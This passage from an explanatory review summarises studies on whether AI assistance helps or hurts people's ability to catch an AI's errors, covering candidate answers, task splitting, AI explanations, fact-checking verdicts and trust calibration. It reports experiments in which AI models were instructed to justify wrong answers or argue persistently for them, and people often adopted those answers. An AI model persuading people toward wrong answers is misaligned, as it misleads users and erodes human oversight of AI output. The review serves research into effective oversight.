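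On the 58 such questions set aside for testing, accuracy was 37.9% without help, 69.0% with the candidates and 72.4% with the task split into parts. The models' knowledge evidently made up for what people didn't know. But Sonnet alone was right on 84.5%, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer. The sample is small, with only 13 unaided raters.

On the fact-finding questions, the assistant's three candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant couldn't search the web, although Sonnet could when it answered the same questions alone. Unaided people may also have searched, but the researchers don't know how many did. The drop shows the harm done by a poorly equipped assistant more than any general effect of advice.

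### How far the results apply

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Differences between the groups could therefore reflect who took part as well as the help they received. Each assistant also used a different model, so the study can't show whether candidates or subtasks help more.

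The researchers deliberately chose questions that are hard for models, keeping only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a model that is nearly always right leaves people little to correct. In everyday use, e is often much lower. If q0 and q1 stayed at their measured values, the three candidates would raise people's overall accuracy whenever Sonnet was wrong on fewer than about 31% of questions, and the task in parts would do so whenever Gemini was wrong on fewer than about 44%.

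So the same help can make people more accurate overall but worse at catching errors. Suppose Sonnet were wrong on 5% of questions. The candidates would raise people's accuracy from 74% to 80%, but accepting every answer from Sonnet would give 95%. A person would be useful only for catching the remaining 5%, and the candidates would reduce the share of those questions that people got right from 37% to 21%. These figures only illustrate the conflict, because people would probably do better on easier questions.

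An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a milder effect. Participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Help therefore doesn't always make people worse at catching errors, but it didn't clearly make them better in either study.

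### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A randomised experiment supports the idea that AI advice itself makes people miss errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 members of the US public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI's explanation of the answer.

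If A is accuracy and B is the share of answers that people accepted, both as proportions, the share of wrong answers they caught is

H = (A − B + 0.3) / 0.6

| What people saw | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% | 25.4 |

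Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with the AI explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as the others. The averages imply a sensitivity (d') between 1.8 and 2.0 in every group, while response bias (c) was about 0.35 with the full article and 1.16 with the explanation. The explanation seems to have made people more lenient without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

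The test was harsh. The AI had instructions to justify each answer, even a wrong one, though it sometimes objected. Participants believed that a different AI was checking whether the answer was correct. An assistant that really looked for errors might do less damage.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, showed separate groups of raters different parts of a fact-checking assistant's output for the same AI-written sentences. They examined the sentences on which the assistant was least sure. Where the assistant's verdict was right, search results with selected quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help, so the quotations did no detectable harm. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the verdict was right, but made raters significantly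 less accurate where it was wrong.

By a later round, raters had gained experience, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them with the difficult sentences. Showing everything, including the assistant's verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy. Help that works for beginners may therefore make experienced raters less accurate.

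An AI assistant's verdict can still be useful when the reader knows the subject and can check the evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether debt collection cases met legal requirements. An assistant recommended a verdict on each requirement and highlighted the relevant passages in the court files. Students with this help were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. But they had legal training and knew from the requirements exactly what to look for.

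### Learning when to distrust the assistant

Lay users might learn from experience how far to trust an assistant, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of the questions with an adviser. In most of the experiments the adviser was an AI model, which the researchers instructed to argue for the right answer every time with some people and for the wrong answer every time with others.

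When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of learning which adviser to trust.

Even feedback did not fully protect them. In the first experiment, people who had just seen the adviser argue for four wrong answers in a row still adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time. The researchers had chosen a fifth question that each person was unsure about, and people are most likely to ask an assistant for help when they are unsure.
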